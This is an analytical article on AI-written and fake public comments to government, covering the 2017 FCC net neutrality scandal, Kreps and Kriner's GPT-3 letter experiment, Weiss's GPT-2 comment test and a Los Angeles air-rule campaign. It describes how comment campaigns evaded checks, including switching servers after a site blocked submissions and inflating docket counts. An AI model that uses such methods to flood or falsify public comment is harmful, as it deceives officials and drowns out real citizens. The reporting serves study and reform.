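# Douglas Kriner and the debate over AI-generated public comments to government

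## Public comment and the fake net neutrality comments of 2017

Douglas Kriner is a political scientist and the Clinton Rossiter Professor in American Institutions at Cornell University. His colleague Sarah Kreps directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute and studies technology, national security and public policy. In 2020 the two sent AI-written and human-written letters to US state legislators to see which got answers. Based on the results, they argued that AI could also undermine public comment, the process that lets anyone respond to a rule a government agency proposes. Their argument relies on a case from 2017, before today's language models existed, when millions of fake comments reached a federal agency.

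### How the comment process works

Congress writes most statutes in broad terms and leaves agencies to work out the binding details through rulemaking, a process governed by the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes the steps in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). With some exceptions, an agency must first publish notice of its proposed rule. It then opens a period for interested persons to submit "data, views, or arguments" and collects the submissions in a docket, the official file of the proceeding. The agency must consider the relevant material in the docket and include a short statement of basis and purpose with the final rule.

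The courts have added a duty to consider and respond to significant comments, as the Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). Richard Pierce, a law professor who attached his own statement to the ACUS recommendation, explains that a court will reject a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency fails to address well-supported objections. The duty depends on what a comment says rather than on how many people send it, so one engineer with good data can oblige an agency to answer, while a million comments that only express support may require very little of it.

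Pierce and Nina Mendelson disagree about whether the million should count for something. Pierce blames the whole problem of mass and fake comments on a mistaken public belief that rulemaking is a plebiscite, and says the number of comments on each side cannot measure public opinion. Mendelson, in another statement attached to the same recommendation, agrees that rulemaking is not a plebiscite but argues that ordinary people's views are relevant wherever a statute asks an agency to weigh values. Her example is a Coast Guard plan for live-fire practice zones in the Great Lakes, which the agency thought justified but eventually abandoned. She argues that it would have foreseen the resistance had it properly sought comment. She considers a large volume of comments a "yellow flag" that should prompt the agency to investigate. Brookings notes that agencies insist that comment is not a vote, yet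 have occasionally cited the percentage of comments in favour of a rule. On Pierce's view, fake comments are mostly a nuisance to the staff who sort them, while on Mendelson's they distort information that agencies may properly use.

Online filing made the dispute urgent. The federal eRulemaking programme put dockets on the web, and its shared site, Regulations.gov, now has an interface through which an organiser's software can submit comments in bulk. Some agencies, including the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), run their own filing systems. *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Corcoran, 2023) describes online filing as opening the way to campaigns that send agencies thousands and sometimes millions of comments. Easier filing has not given everyone an equal voice, though. *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026)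 describes a process that well-resourced actors with specialised knowledge have long dominated.

### Mass, computer-generated and malattributed comments

ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021) distinguishes three problems in public comment dockets that people often confuse. In a mass comment campaign, one organiser gathers many comments, often with the same wording. In the 2017 proceeding, 2.8 million comments contained text from a form on battleforthenet.com. A computer-generated comment has text produced by software. According to Inverse's *Fake net neutrality remarks*, the data scientist Jeff Kao found at least 1.3 million of these in the same docket, all built from a single template with key phrases varied. A malattributed comment carries the name of someone who did not write or approve it, or who does not exist. One such comment, which urged the FCC to drop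 net neutrality, used the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau County, New York, who had died seven years earlier.

Any of these can occur without the others. A retired teacher who signs an advocacy group's form letter has joined a mass campaign, but her comment is neither false nor automated. If she instead asks a language model to organize her own objections and files the result under her own name, the comment is computer-generated but still hers. If a neighbour writes an original letter and signs it with her name, the comment is malattributed, even though no campaign or software was involved.

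According to Inverse, a consultancy called Media Bridge filed many comments in 2017 that combined variations on a template with names from a data breach.

### The 2017 docket

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some of it or charging extra to carry it faster. The FCC adopted net neutrality rules in 2015, under President Obama. In 2017, under a new chairman, Ajit Pai, it proposed to repeal them and took comments from 27 April to 30 August. It received about 22 million submissions, compared with nearly four million in the previous round in 2014.

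New York Attorney General Letitia James published the findings of a long investigation in May 2021. Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General*, an Associated Press article, that her office had judged nearly 18 million of the comments fake. More than 8.5 million of them supported repeal and came from a campaign that the broadband industry had paid for. Another 7.7 million opposed repeal and came from one 19-year-old in California. A further 1.6 million, many with postal addresses outside the United States, also opposed repeal and came from a source that the office could not identify.

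The industry's money went through Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T, Comcast and the main trade associations. Arbel puts the cost of generating the fake comments at $4.2 million, while Pierce's statement puts the industry's payments to consultants at $8.2 million. Unlike Pierce, who considers the number of comments irrelevant, the sponsors thought it mattered. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* quotes internal messages in which the organisers hoped to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. One executive, himself a former FCC chairman, wanted Pai to be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position".

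This was designed as an ordinary mass comment campaign. The organisers hired lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details and sell them, to find real supporters and get their consent. About 80% of the comments were to come through "co-registration", in which a website offers rewards such as discounted children's films or free trials of male enhancement products in exchange for personal information, and shows a request to join the campaign beside the offer. The rest were to come from advertisements elsewhere on the web.

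Nearly every firm submitted comments in people's names without asking them. Fluent, the largest, submitted about 4.8 million and "never asked a single person for their consent", according to James's report, quoted in Gizmodo's *Telecoms Paid Henchmen to Flood FCC With Anti-Net Neutrality Comments*. A small Californian advertising company told its clients that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to take part. It had copied about 1.4 million of the names from stolen records posted online in 2016, and most of the remainder, about 100,000, from a list it had supplied for a different FCC proceeding the year before. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* identifies the company as LCX Digital and reports that Broadband for America hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired LCX. The same broadband campaign also targeted legislators'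 mail, the subject of Kreps and Kriner's experiment, by sending half a million fake letters to Congress.

The Californian student used only automated software and made-up names, and met little resistance. James's report found "few, if any, measures in place" to stop automated filing when the proceeding opened, as quoted in Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments on FCC's Net Neutrality* (2021). Invented and stolen names both mislead the agency, but stolen names also attribute comments to real people, living or dead, and a dead person's family may come across them.

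Published figures for the case sometimes differ. Gizmodo attributes 9.3 million comments to the student, but that is the total for both batches opposing repeal. A law review article, *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), also counts 9.3 million malattributed comments. That figure appears to omit the industry's 8.5 million, even though those also used the names of people who had not agreed to it.

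### How the pattern came to light

Anyone could download the docket, and researchers at the Pew Research Center did so while the FCC was still considering repeal. Their report, *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality*, compared the texts using cosine similarity, a measure that runs from 0 to 1, and treated comments that scored 0.95 or above as the same. By that test, only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique. Seven texts made up 38% of the total, and six of the seven argued against the rules.

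On nine occasions, the FCC received more than 75,000 comments in a single second. The largest burst, at 2:57:15 p.m. on 19 July, contained 475,482 comments, almost all in favour of net neutrality. Of all the comments submitted, 57% came with a disposable email address or one that appeared more than once, and nearly 17,000 gave the commenter's name as "Net Neutrality". The FCC had a procedure for validating email addresses, but Pew Research Center could confirm its use for only 3% of comments.

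Repetition shows that somebody organised the comments, but they may still be genuine. Pew Research Center noted that there is nothing inherently wrong with filing in bulk, and millions of people may really have clicked on a form. Comments that differ in wording can also be fake. In one burst of 86,237 comments on 24 May, no two were identical, yet all followed one pattern. One complained that "Obama's policy" had reversed a market that worked "supremely well", and another that "the previous administration's policy" had disrupted one that worked "fabulously smoothly". Kao caught 1.3 million comments of this sort because his method, according to Fortune (2017), went beyond matching identical strings of text. The Technology Policy Institute found similar faults in the 2014 docket, but by 2017 the form letters had become harder to recognise. Crude word substitution had already begun to defeat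 searches for identical text, and Kreps and Kriner expect language models to complete this trend.

Investigators needed evidence from outside the comments to prove that the names were false. BuzzFeed News used court records, business filings and dozens of interviews as well as the comments themselves for its 2019 investigation, which named Media Bridge and LCX. James's office had the campaign's internal documents. Better-written comments would not have protected the culprits from either inquiry, but they might have raised too little suspicion for anyone to start one.

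### Detection, effect and penalties

The public knew broadly before the vote that the docket was full of fake comments. The advocacy group Fight for the Future warned of them in May 2017, Kao published his analysis in November, and the attorneys general of 18 states asked the FCC to delay the vote, as Converge Digest reported. BuzzFeed News named two of the firms in 2019, and James's report gave the full count in 2021. The FCC contributed little to exposing the fakes. When people complained that someone had used their names, the agency, by its own account, invited them to submit a filing of their own.

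The fake comments probably did not change the decision. The FCC voted 3–2 along party lines for repeal on 14 December 2017. Its order, quoted in Decker's *FCC says fake comments won't delay its net neutrality repeal*, refused any delay over "non-substantive comments (on which the Commission did not rely)", and Pai later told members of Congress that false names "did not affect the Commission's actual decision making". The agency had reason to say this whether or not it was true. But Pai had moved quickly towards repeal, and the two sides had close to equal numbers of fakes, so the fakes would nearly have cancelled out even if the agency had simply counted comments. A federal court upheld the repeal in 2019.

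The docket became useless as a measure of public opinion. Kao estimated that 99.7% of the "organic" comments, those that were neither duplicates nor prewritten, wanted to keep the rules. Broadband for America commissioned a study that used its own method to sort the "fake and unverifiable" material and reported 69.9% in favour of repeal. Next TV's *Cos. Working for ISP-Backed Group Scammed Net Neutrality Docket* gives both figures.

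Randolph May, who has filed comments in every net neutrality proceeding over some fifteen years, wrote in a third statement attached to the ACUS recommendation that the flood of comments often made it close to impossible to search the docket for those with real information. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* nonetheless concludes that such comments were not a crisis "at this time" and that there was no evidence of widespread harm to the substance of rules. That is a fair reading of the record up to April 2022, but the conclusion predates ChatGPT.

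The subcontractors paid the penalties. In 2021 Fluent agreed to pay $3.7 million, React2Media $550,000 and Opt-Intelligence $150,000, according to Inside Towers' *NY AG Fines Companies That Spammed FCC With Fake Comments*. The Independent reported that three more firms, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient, agreed in 2023 to pay a total of $615,000. The broadband companies paid nothing. James's office found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs, but it had no evidence that the companies or their lobbying firm had direct knowledge of the fraud, and it concluded that they had not broken New York law. Neither round of settlements included the student.

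## Kreps and Kriner's experiment, their argument and its use by others

The fake comments of 2017 came from templates, which leave a pattern. In 2020 Kreps and Kriner tested what might happen once software could write a new letter every time. Kreps had been an early academic collaborator of OpenAI, and the two used its GPT-3, then the leading language model, to write to state legislators across the United States.

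### The experiment

Kreps and Kriner describe their method in a March 2023 Brookings essay, *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. According to Blackwood (2023), in Cornell's press release *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*, the researchers then gave GPT-3 twelve of these letters, one for each side of each issue, and generated 100 new ones for every combination. That makes 1,200 machine-written letters. Kreps and Kriner call this step training, though showing a model a few examples and asking it to "write a right-wing letter on gun control" is closer to what people now call prompting.

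Their essay prints the opening paragraphs of two letters, one by a student and one by GPT-3. The student describes being "appalled" by a television interview about school shootings, while GPT-3's letter begins "I hope this letter finds you well". The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, by a former congressman who is their colleague at Cornell, prints the same two paragraphs with the labels reversed. The researchers' labels are more likely to be right, but the prose alone would not show which letter GPT-3 wrote.

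Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) reports that the researchers first called about 30 legislators' offices in seven states to ask how much email they received, so that spam filters would not catch the letters. They made up senders' names by combining common first names from Social Security records with common surnames from the census. A program then sent an email every other day, alternating between letters written by students and letters written by GPT-3. It sent 32,398 emails to roughly 7,200 legislators, each of whom received four or five, with equal numbers of each kind on average. Afterwards the researchers told the legislators what they had done and why.

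Legislators answered 17.3% of the students' letters and 15.4% of GPT-3's. Response rates were nearly identical on gun control and health policy. GPT-3's letters had a slightly higher response rate on education, though the difference was not statistically significant. They had lower response rates on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

### The size of the gap

Kreps and Kriner usually give the overall difference in reply rates as 2%, meaning percentage points. A thousand student letters would get 173 replies and a thousand GPT-3 letters would get 154, about 11% fewer. That is still a modest difference for a model that many people would now consider primitive, but it is several times larger than the 2% drop in replies that a reader might infer.

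The published totals are enough for a rough margin of error. Suppose that the emails split evenly, with about 16,200 of each kind, and that every reply was independent of the others. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.173 × 0.827 / 16,200 + 0.154 × 0.846 / 16,200) ≈ 0.0041,

or 0.41 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.7 points, or from 6% to 16% fewer replies. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap this size, and Blackwood also reports that it was statistically significant.

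The calculation assumes independence, which is not quite right. Each legislator received both kinds of letter, so an office that answers everyone, or no one, adds little noise to the comparison. Accounting for this would narrow the margin slightly, but accounting for repeated texts would widen it. GPT-3's 1,200 letters each went out about 13 times on average. If the students' side of the experiment consisted only of the twelve letters that GPT-3 was shown, each of those went out about 1,350 times, and one unusually moving or clumsy letter could have shifted the result. The true margin might then be much wider than the calculated one.

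The results for individual issues are even less certain. Each of the six issues had only about 2,700 emails of each kind, which gives a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The true gap on gun control, where the results were "virtually identical", could therefore be as large as the overall gap.

Kreps and Kriner's accounts differ on two numbers. Their October 2023 essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, *How AI Threatens Democracy*, puts the total at about 35,000 emails, while the Brookings essay puts it at 32,398. The exact count is the better figure, and 35,000 looks like a rounded total based on five emails each to some 7,000 people. The more important difference is in the gap for policing, reproductive rights and taxes, which the Brookings essay gives as 4% and the later essay gives as an average of 2%.

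The 4% figure fits the overall result better than the 2% in the later essay. If each issue had about the same number of emails, the overall gap of 1.9 points is the average of the six gaps. Two of those were close to zero, and GPT-3 was ahead on education, so the remaining three must average at least 3.8 points. An average of 2 points would give an overall gap of about 1 at most. The 2% is probably the overall result, mistakenly applied to the three issues where GPT-3 did worst. With a response rate near 17%, a gap of 4 points means that GPT-3's emails got almost a quarter fewer replies on half the issues.

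### What a reply can show

Kreps and Kriner treat the response rate as a measure of credibility. Political scientists had already used response rates to look for discrimination, by sending legislators the same kinds of request under Hispanic, Black or Muslim names and comparing how many were answered. Kreps and Kriner reasoned that busy legislators would not answer plainly robotic messages and would give priority to real constituents.

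One of Kreps and Kriner's own examples shows that a reply is weak evidence that a letter passed as human. GPT-3 wrote a letter on gun control from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father. The legislator wrote back, agreed about the Second Amendment, asked whether Rebecca was really the writer's name and proposed a meeting in person. The office had noticed something wrong, but by the study's measure its reply presumably counts as a success for GPT-3. Kreps and Kriner also found that GPT-3 was particularly prone to inconsistency in right-wing letters on gun control. Yet gun control was one of the issues on which human and AI letters had matching response rates, which suggests that many offices answer without reading closely enough to judge who wrote the letter.

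A lack of reply is just as hard to interpret. Legislators ignored more than four-fifths of the letters that people had written, and they can hardly have thought machines wrote them all. The letters may also have differed in more than authorship. If the students wrote with more feeling or detail, GPT-3's letters may have received fewer replies because they were duller, not because they seemed fake. A third set of obviously automated letters would have shown how far the response rate falls when an office recognises a fake.

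The comparison has a further limit, which the coverage mostly left out. The students' letters did not come from constituents either. In this report's terms, every email was malattributed, and only half were computer-generated. The experiment therefore measured how machine-written text changes a falsely attributed letter's chance of getting a reply, not how well legislators tell real constituents from invented ones.

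Some legislators explained afterwards how they spot fake letters. They disregarded letters with no sign that the writer lived locally, and in small districts they distrusted names they did not know. Those clues would also have counted against the students' letters. One legislator from a less affluent district gave a reason that applies more to the AI letters. He said they were too formal, while his constituents "write like they talk".

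These answers also predate ChatGPT. Models now write far better than GPT-3 and are much less likely to produce a letter from a single father called Rebecca. But many legislative staff now have reason to suspect a fluent letter, which few had in 2020. A repeat of the experiment might therefore find a smaller or larger gap.

### The argument about agencies

The two 2023 essays move from legislators' mail to public comments. *How AI Threatens Democracy* warns that generative AI could harm representation in a second way, by "rendering obsolete the public-comment process". The argument is that officials treat what people write to them as a sign of what the public wants, partly because the effort of writing shows that the writer cares. Repeated wording gave away the fake net neutrality comments, but language models can now produce any number of unique texts at almost no cost. The predicted result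 is that future floods of fake comments will pass unnoticed and it will become "all but impossible for agencies to learn about genuine public preferences".

Legislators appear to read their mail this way. The former congressman in The New Republic recalls that his briefing memos usually included a tally of constituents' emails and calls on an upcoming vote. The premise is weaker for agencies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of how comments bring evidence to regulators, notes that regulators stress a comment's substance. It also cites Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text.

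Kriner has conceded much of this himself. In November 2023 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, published *Artificial Intelligence, Participatory Democracy, and Responsive Government*, which he co-wrote. It refers to the "well-documented tendency of regulators to discount most comments" about preferences or values in favour of a few technical ones. If agencies already discount such comments, a flood of false ones would do less to distort their decisions. The report criticises this tendency in its own right, because it favours groups that can afford technical work. Mendelson would agree, and would still consider the loss of a reliable signal serious. Someone who agrees with Pierce that the number of comments never measured public opinion would have much less reason to worry about that loss.

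The second premise, that unique text is now nearly free, is true. Kreps told Gothamist that a user can "keep hitting this regenerate button" and get something new each time. But it is unclear how much this changes. The broadband industry's campaign paid about 50 cents for each fake comment in 2017, on the lower of the published costs. That money was supposed to pay for real people's consent rather than for prose, so text was already the cheap part. Kreps also told Blackwood that the step from writing a letter to writing an email was arguably "a lot bigger" than the step from online templates to GPT-3. That remark fits poorly with the prediction that the comment process will become obsolete.

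The argument's third premise departs furthest from the record. The Brookings essay says the government "foiled the attempt only because of the inadequacy of the technology", citing the small share of comments that were unique. But that share describes the whole docket, including form letters that real supporters of both sides had willingly signed. *How AI Threatens Democracy* goes further and applies the point to the fakes alone, saying that more than 90% of the eight million comments for repeal were not unique and that this exposed them. Repetition did make people suspicious, but it could not show which names were false. The FCC also went ahead with its vote, so the government did little to foil the attempt.

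Both essays also simplify who was responsible. The *Journal of Democracy* essay says "bots" flooded the FCC with comments for repeal. That word fits the Californian student, whom the Brookings essay mentions, but he opposed repeal. It does not fit the industry's side, where lead generators falsely claimed that people had agreed to take part, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) reports. A better writing program would have made no difference to that. Blackwood's press release wrongly states that "natural language models" generated the millions of messages in 2017; they came from form letters and templates with substituted phrases.

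The 2017 docket was already useless as a count of opinion before language models played any part, so the essays are right about the danger but date it too late. This leaves the narrower conclusion that a language model would remove one early warning, the repeated phrase, and might let a flood of comments go unnoticed for longer. The experiment supports even that only indirectly. It tested single letters, sent at a pace chosen to avoid attracting attention, and an official who finds one letter plausible may still be suspicious of 100,000 that arrive in an afternoon. It also studied legislators rather than agencies. Legislators have voters to please and answer letters one at a time, while an agency responds to comments together when it issues the final rule, so the response rate has no real equivalent there.

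### Press, policy and scholarly use

*New Media & Society* published the study on 20 March 2023, six days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the timing brought it more attention than experiments on legislative mail usually get. Gothamist's headline said that politicians "can't tell the difference", and its article repeated that "They couldn't." The New Republic said that legislators were "conned by code" and that it was "virtually impossible" to separate fake from heartfelt sentiment. These claims overstate the result, because legislators as a group did respond differently to the two kinds of letter, and on three issues the difference was large. The title of Cornell's own release, which says only that lawmakers "struggle", is more accurate.

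Both articles were better than their boldest lines suggest. The New Republic reported the red flags that legislators had noticed. It also quoted Kriner, who said that officials, "elected and nonelected", now have strong incentives to doubt what email can tell them about public preferences. Gothamist asked outsiders about the study. John Kaehny of the watchdog group Reinvent Albany called it "a toe in the water" and pointed out that a real manipulator could take names from a voter database. This would defeat legislators who check whether a sender lives in their district. Susan Lerner of Common Cause New York thought email was the wrong place to look because politicians now pay more attention to social media.

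On 19 May 2023 Kreps presented the work to the president's science advisers. Her slides, *The Perils and Prospects of Generative AI in Democratic Representation* (2023), include a chart of response rates by issue, so the advisers could see that the gap varied. The slides focus on elected leaders and their mail, but they also propose using language models to filter out inauthentic messages and to connect legislators with constituents, which are more hopeful uses than those the press had emphasized.

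Scholars have mostly cited the study for a single claim, and have tended to drop its qualifications. *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* (2023) says that legislators and their staff were "unable to differentiate" AI-written letters from human ones, and that the AI letters drew "only 2 percent fewer responses". The correct figure is 11% fewer. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) cites what is evidently the same study as showing that legislators "couldn't tell the difference", and uses it to illustrate how AI could assist astroturfing. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, use the more careful phrase "largely cannot distinguish". They planned a survey experiment to test whether people who learn that AI can write political letters become less inclined to write their own or to believe that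 politicians value them. If they do, people could send fewer letters of their own even where nobody is sending fake ones.

The *Journal of Democracy* essay has stayed in circulation longer than the press coverage. A Chinese translation, *人工智能如何威胁民主* (2025), appeared two years after the original. Jackson and Woolley (2025) cite the original in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, where they argue that generative AI makes manipulation of public comment like that of 2017 much easier to scale and refine. Their essay, also published in Spanish as *Los peligros reales de la IA para la democracia* (2026), is otherwise wary of alarm. They conclude from the 2024 elections that the sheer volume of misleading content is worth little on an internet already full of it. Volume may matter more in a docket, where someone might count the comments.

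The Brennan Center report brought the argument into lawmaking. It describes the experiment at some length but attributes it only to "researchers", without mentioning that one of them, Kriner, co-wrote the report. The Brennan Center's press release *Technology and Elections Experts on AI's Benefits and Dangers to 2024 Elections* (2023) lists him first of the report's three authors, before Mekela Panditharatne and Daniel Weiner. The report therefore offers no independent confirmation. It repeats the figures from the *Journal of Democracy* essay, including the doubtful 2%, and presents the FCC case as an example of how "antagonists can use AI tools".

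In April 2026 a California Senate committee quoted three paragraphs of that report in its analysis of *SB 1159* (2026), a bill on AI and public participation. The committee credited Panditharatne and Weiner but not Kriner, and introduced the quotation by saying that "AI bots flooded the system almost a decade ago". The quoted paragraphs cover the FCC and the general promise and risks of AI. Neither this analysis nor two other committee analyses of the bill mention the experiment. California's legislators therefore received the weakest part of the argument, its account of 2017, without the evidence Kreps and Kriner had gathered from legislators.

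## The view that false names and content matter more than machine authorship

Several scholars who study agency rulemaking see much less danger in machine-written comments than Kreps and Kriner do. They think agencies should care more about whether a comment is sound and whether a real person endorses it than about whether software helped with the wording.

### Why the drafter may not matter

Steven Balla and colleagues set out this position in a 2021 report for ACUS, which became the article *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*. In 2020 they interviewed staff at the FCC, the Environmental Protection Agency and other bodies that receive many comments. The interviewees were not a random sample, and their experience was with form letters and templates. Balla and colleagues found no crisis at the time and concluded that the technology behind such comments could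 also help agencies read them.

Bridget Dooling, who worked on the ACUS report, and Mark Febrizio extended the argument to language models in Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* (2023). Like Pierce, they do not regard rulemaking as a vote. They argue that the law generally does not allow agencies to weigh public opinion, and that commenters are not a representative sample, so even genuine comments would not measure public opinion well. The APA requires only that the commenter be a "person", regardless of who or what drafted the text. If a comment correctly points out that an agency left installation costs out of its estimate, the agency has the same mistake to fix whether an engineer or ChatGPT wrote the comment. Dooling and Febrizio therefore doubt that detecting AI text would help an agency much, since it would have no obvious grounds for discounting a comment it knew to be machine-written.

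They also think AI could help people who rarely take part. Few people outside organised interests know what a persuasive comment looks like. Someone could ask a chatbot to write a comment telling the Consumer Product Safety Commission that she supports a rule on fireworks because they can traumatise small children and pets. The software would only put her own view and reason into the right format. Campaigners can use chatbots too. When Dooling and Febrizio asked ChatGPT to object to a Labor Department proposal, it produced something comparable to a mass campaign letter, and it produced one in support just as easily.

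In January 2023, Febrizio wrote alone for the GW Regulatory Studies Center that ChatGPT was unlikely to bring "novel problems" to the comment process. The later joint essay concedes that a language model could defeat the software agencies use to group similar comments. That software lets staff read one form letter instead of 50,000 copies, but a language model can put the same idea in 50,000 different ways. Staff must still find and answer every significant point, so opponents of a rule could delay it by submitting large amounts of varied text. Regulations.gov limits this somewhat by restricting an organisation's software to 500 comments an hour. At that rate, submitting the comments the FCC received in its busiest second of 2017 would have taken about 40 days.

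Dooling and Febrizio also worry about invented evidence. The ACUS researchers had thought false comments unlikely to mislead agencies because of how staff evaluate them. But a language model can produce a false comment that appears to contain data. Staff usually check such claims, and courts can review the result, but neither safeguard is certain to work. If agencies could no longer tell honest comments from malicious ones, they might discount them all, which economists call a pooling equilibrium. Kreps and Kriner predict a similar outcome, but Dooling and Febrizio think it can be avoided, partly because the APA does not let agencies dismiss comments wholesale.

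Agencies have since begun to sort comments with AI, which may handle varied wording better. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. This creates a legal problem because agencies must explain their decisions, and few current AI systems reach conclusions in a way anyone can trace. Sorting comments by support and opposition also fits poorly with the claim that numbers do not matter, since it is the first step in counting them.

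### Values and legitimacy

Kreps and Kriner's concern with public preferences offers a reply similar to Mendelson's point about values. How many asthma cases a rule would prevent is a technical question, but no engineer's comment can settle how much households should pay to prevent them. The comment process was meant to help with such choices from the beginning. A 1941 report that helped lay the foundation for the APA said that agencies must learn the "frequently clashing viewpoints of those whom its regulations will affect".

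The other half of the reply is about legitimacy. Most officials who write binding rules never face an election, and people have more reason to accept a rule if they had a real chance to contest it. People who believe that machine-written comments fill the docket may doubt they have that chance, even if the agency answers every technical point correctly.

Checking names would not fully restore what Kreps and Kriner fear losing. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* (2026) mentions a British service that lets someone register an objection to housing projects and then automatically sends it to every project under review. The comments are not malattributed, because the objector is real and has agreed to this, but they tell a planner almost nothing about how much the objector minds any particular building. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator,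 told the magazine that public engagement had always needed "some friction, some effort", which AI can reduce to zero. That need not concern anyone who wants only facts and arguments from comments. No experiment will settle this disagreement about what comments are for, but there is evidence on some of the two camps' other disagreements.

### Recognising machine-written comments

The best-known test on a real docket predates Kreps and Kriner's. In October 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, sent machine-written comments to a federal website collecting views on Idaho's plan to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. His paper, *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, describes how he took 18,896 comments about similar plans in 17 other states and replaced the names of those states,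 their cities and their governors with Idaho's. He then used the comments to further train the smallest version of GPT-2, the predecessor of the model Kreps and Kriner used. The model produced 179,034 comments. Weiss read about 2,000 and kept the 1,001 that seemed most coherent and relevant.

A program on an old laptop submitted the comments over four days, pausing for random intervals. The website blocked the laptop's address after 897, so the program sent the remaining 104 through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. The 1,001 comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 received. Weiss put the cost at under $100. When the comment period closed, he told the agency what he had done and withdrew all the comments he had submitted.

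To test whether people could spot the fakes, he recruited paid online workers and first gave them six easy examples. The 108 who got at least five right then judged 20 comments each, drawn from a pool of 50 machine-written comments and 50 real ones. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance, and labelled 69% of the machine-written comments and 67% of the real ones as human. Some of the real comments looked worse than the fakes, and a few still contained the words "[Insert Comment Here]", apparently left over from an advocacy group's form.

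The result is less general than the paper's title suggests. Weiss had discarded the weaker half of the comments he read, and the workers spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment. Officials, unlike these workers, know the subject, can compare comments with one another, and may see when and from where each one arrived. Kreps and Kriner's 2020 experiment is the closest to a test on officials. Still, GPT-2 was very weak by today's standards, and later models have made the reader's task harder.

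Weiss's comments also illustrate the administrative-law argument. Many said that work requirements would take coverage away from sick people, an argument like those that had persuaded courts to block similar plans in other states. The agency would have had to consider that point whoever made it, so machine authorship did no harm. Another comment began "I have been a social worker for over 35 years". No such social worker existed, and an official who gave weight to her experience would have been deceived even if Weiss had typed the comment himself.

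### The South Coast vote and the weight of numbers

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its board considered two rules that would have put a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric heat pumps, starting at 30% of sales in 2027 and reaching 90% in 2036. The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. Most of its agenda items attract fewer than ten comments, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. In June 2025 the board rejected them seven to five, against its staff's recommendation.

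The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The Los Angeles Times uncovered its role in early 2026, in an article that Government Technology reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Agency insiders told the paper that the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, but the district's spokeswoman would not say whether they had.

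Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, has given two accounts of how much the emails mattered. In a sponsored magazine article two months after the vote, he said that the platform "made the ultimate difference". After reporters questioned whether the emails were genuine, he called them "an important part of a larger outreach effort" and blamed the district for failing to explain the rules' high cost to residents. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas (SoCalGas), a leading opponent of the rules. He did not say who had paid for the campaign. The first statement was advertising and the second was a defence, so both are weak evidence of what influenced the board.

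The board was also under other pressure. In the weeks before the vote, Bill Essayli, the US attorney for the area, warned that his office would sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Klink says that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. SoCalGas and its allies had encouraged mayors to write and testify, and according to Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026), the opposition campaign wrongly described the rules as a "ban". Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California's boldest clean-air plan in decades* reports the company's response that such outreach is a regular part of any rulemaking. About 250 people also joined the meeting in person or online, many of them worried about cost. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so either the emails or the threat of a lawsuit could easily have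 been decisive.

Even so, the case raises doubts about the claim that volume does not matter. Balla and colleagues drew their conclusions from federal agencies, where career staff analyse comments and courts examine the reasons for a rule. The South Coast board consists of elected and appointed members, including city politicians, who vote in public. They have more in common with the legislators in Kreps and Kriner's experiment than with the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency, so the number of comments may matter a good deal to them even if it matters little to federal agencies.

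Federal comment counts had a more basic flaw, unrelated to AI. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the docket's public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, where the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. They disclosed the flaw in July. On 4 September the General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question from the form but left the old totals in place.

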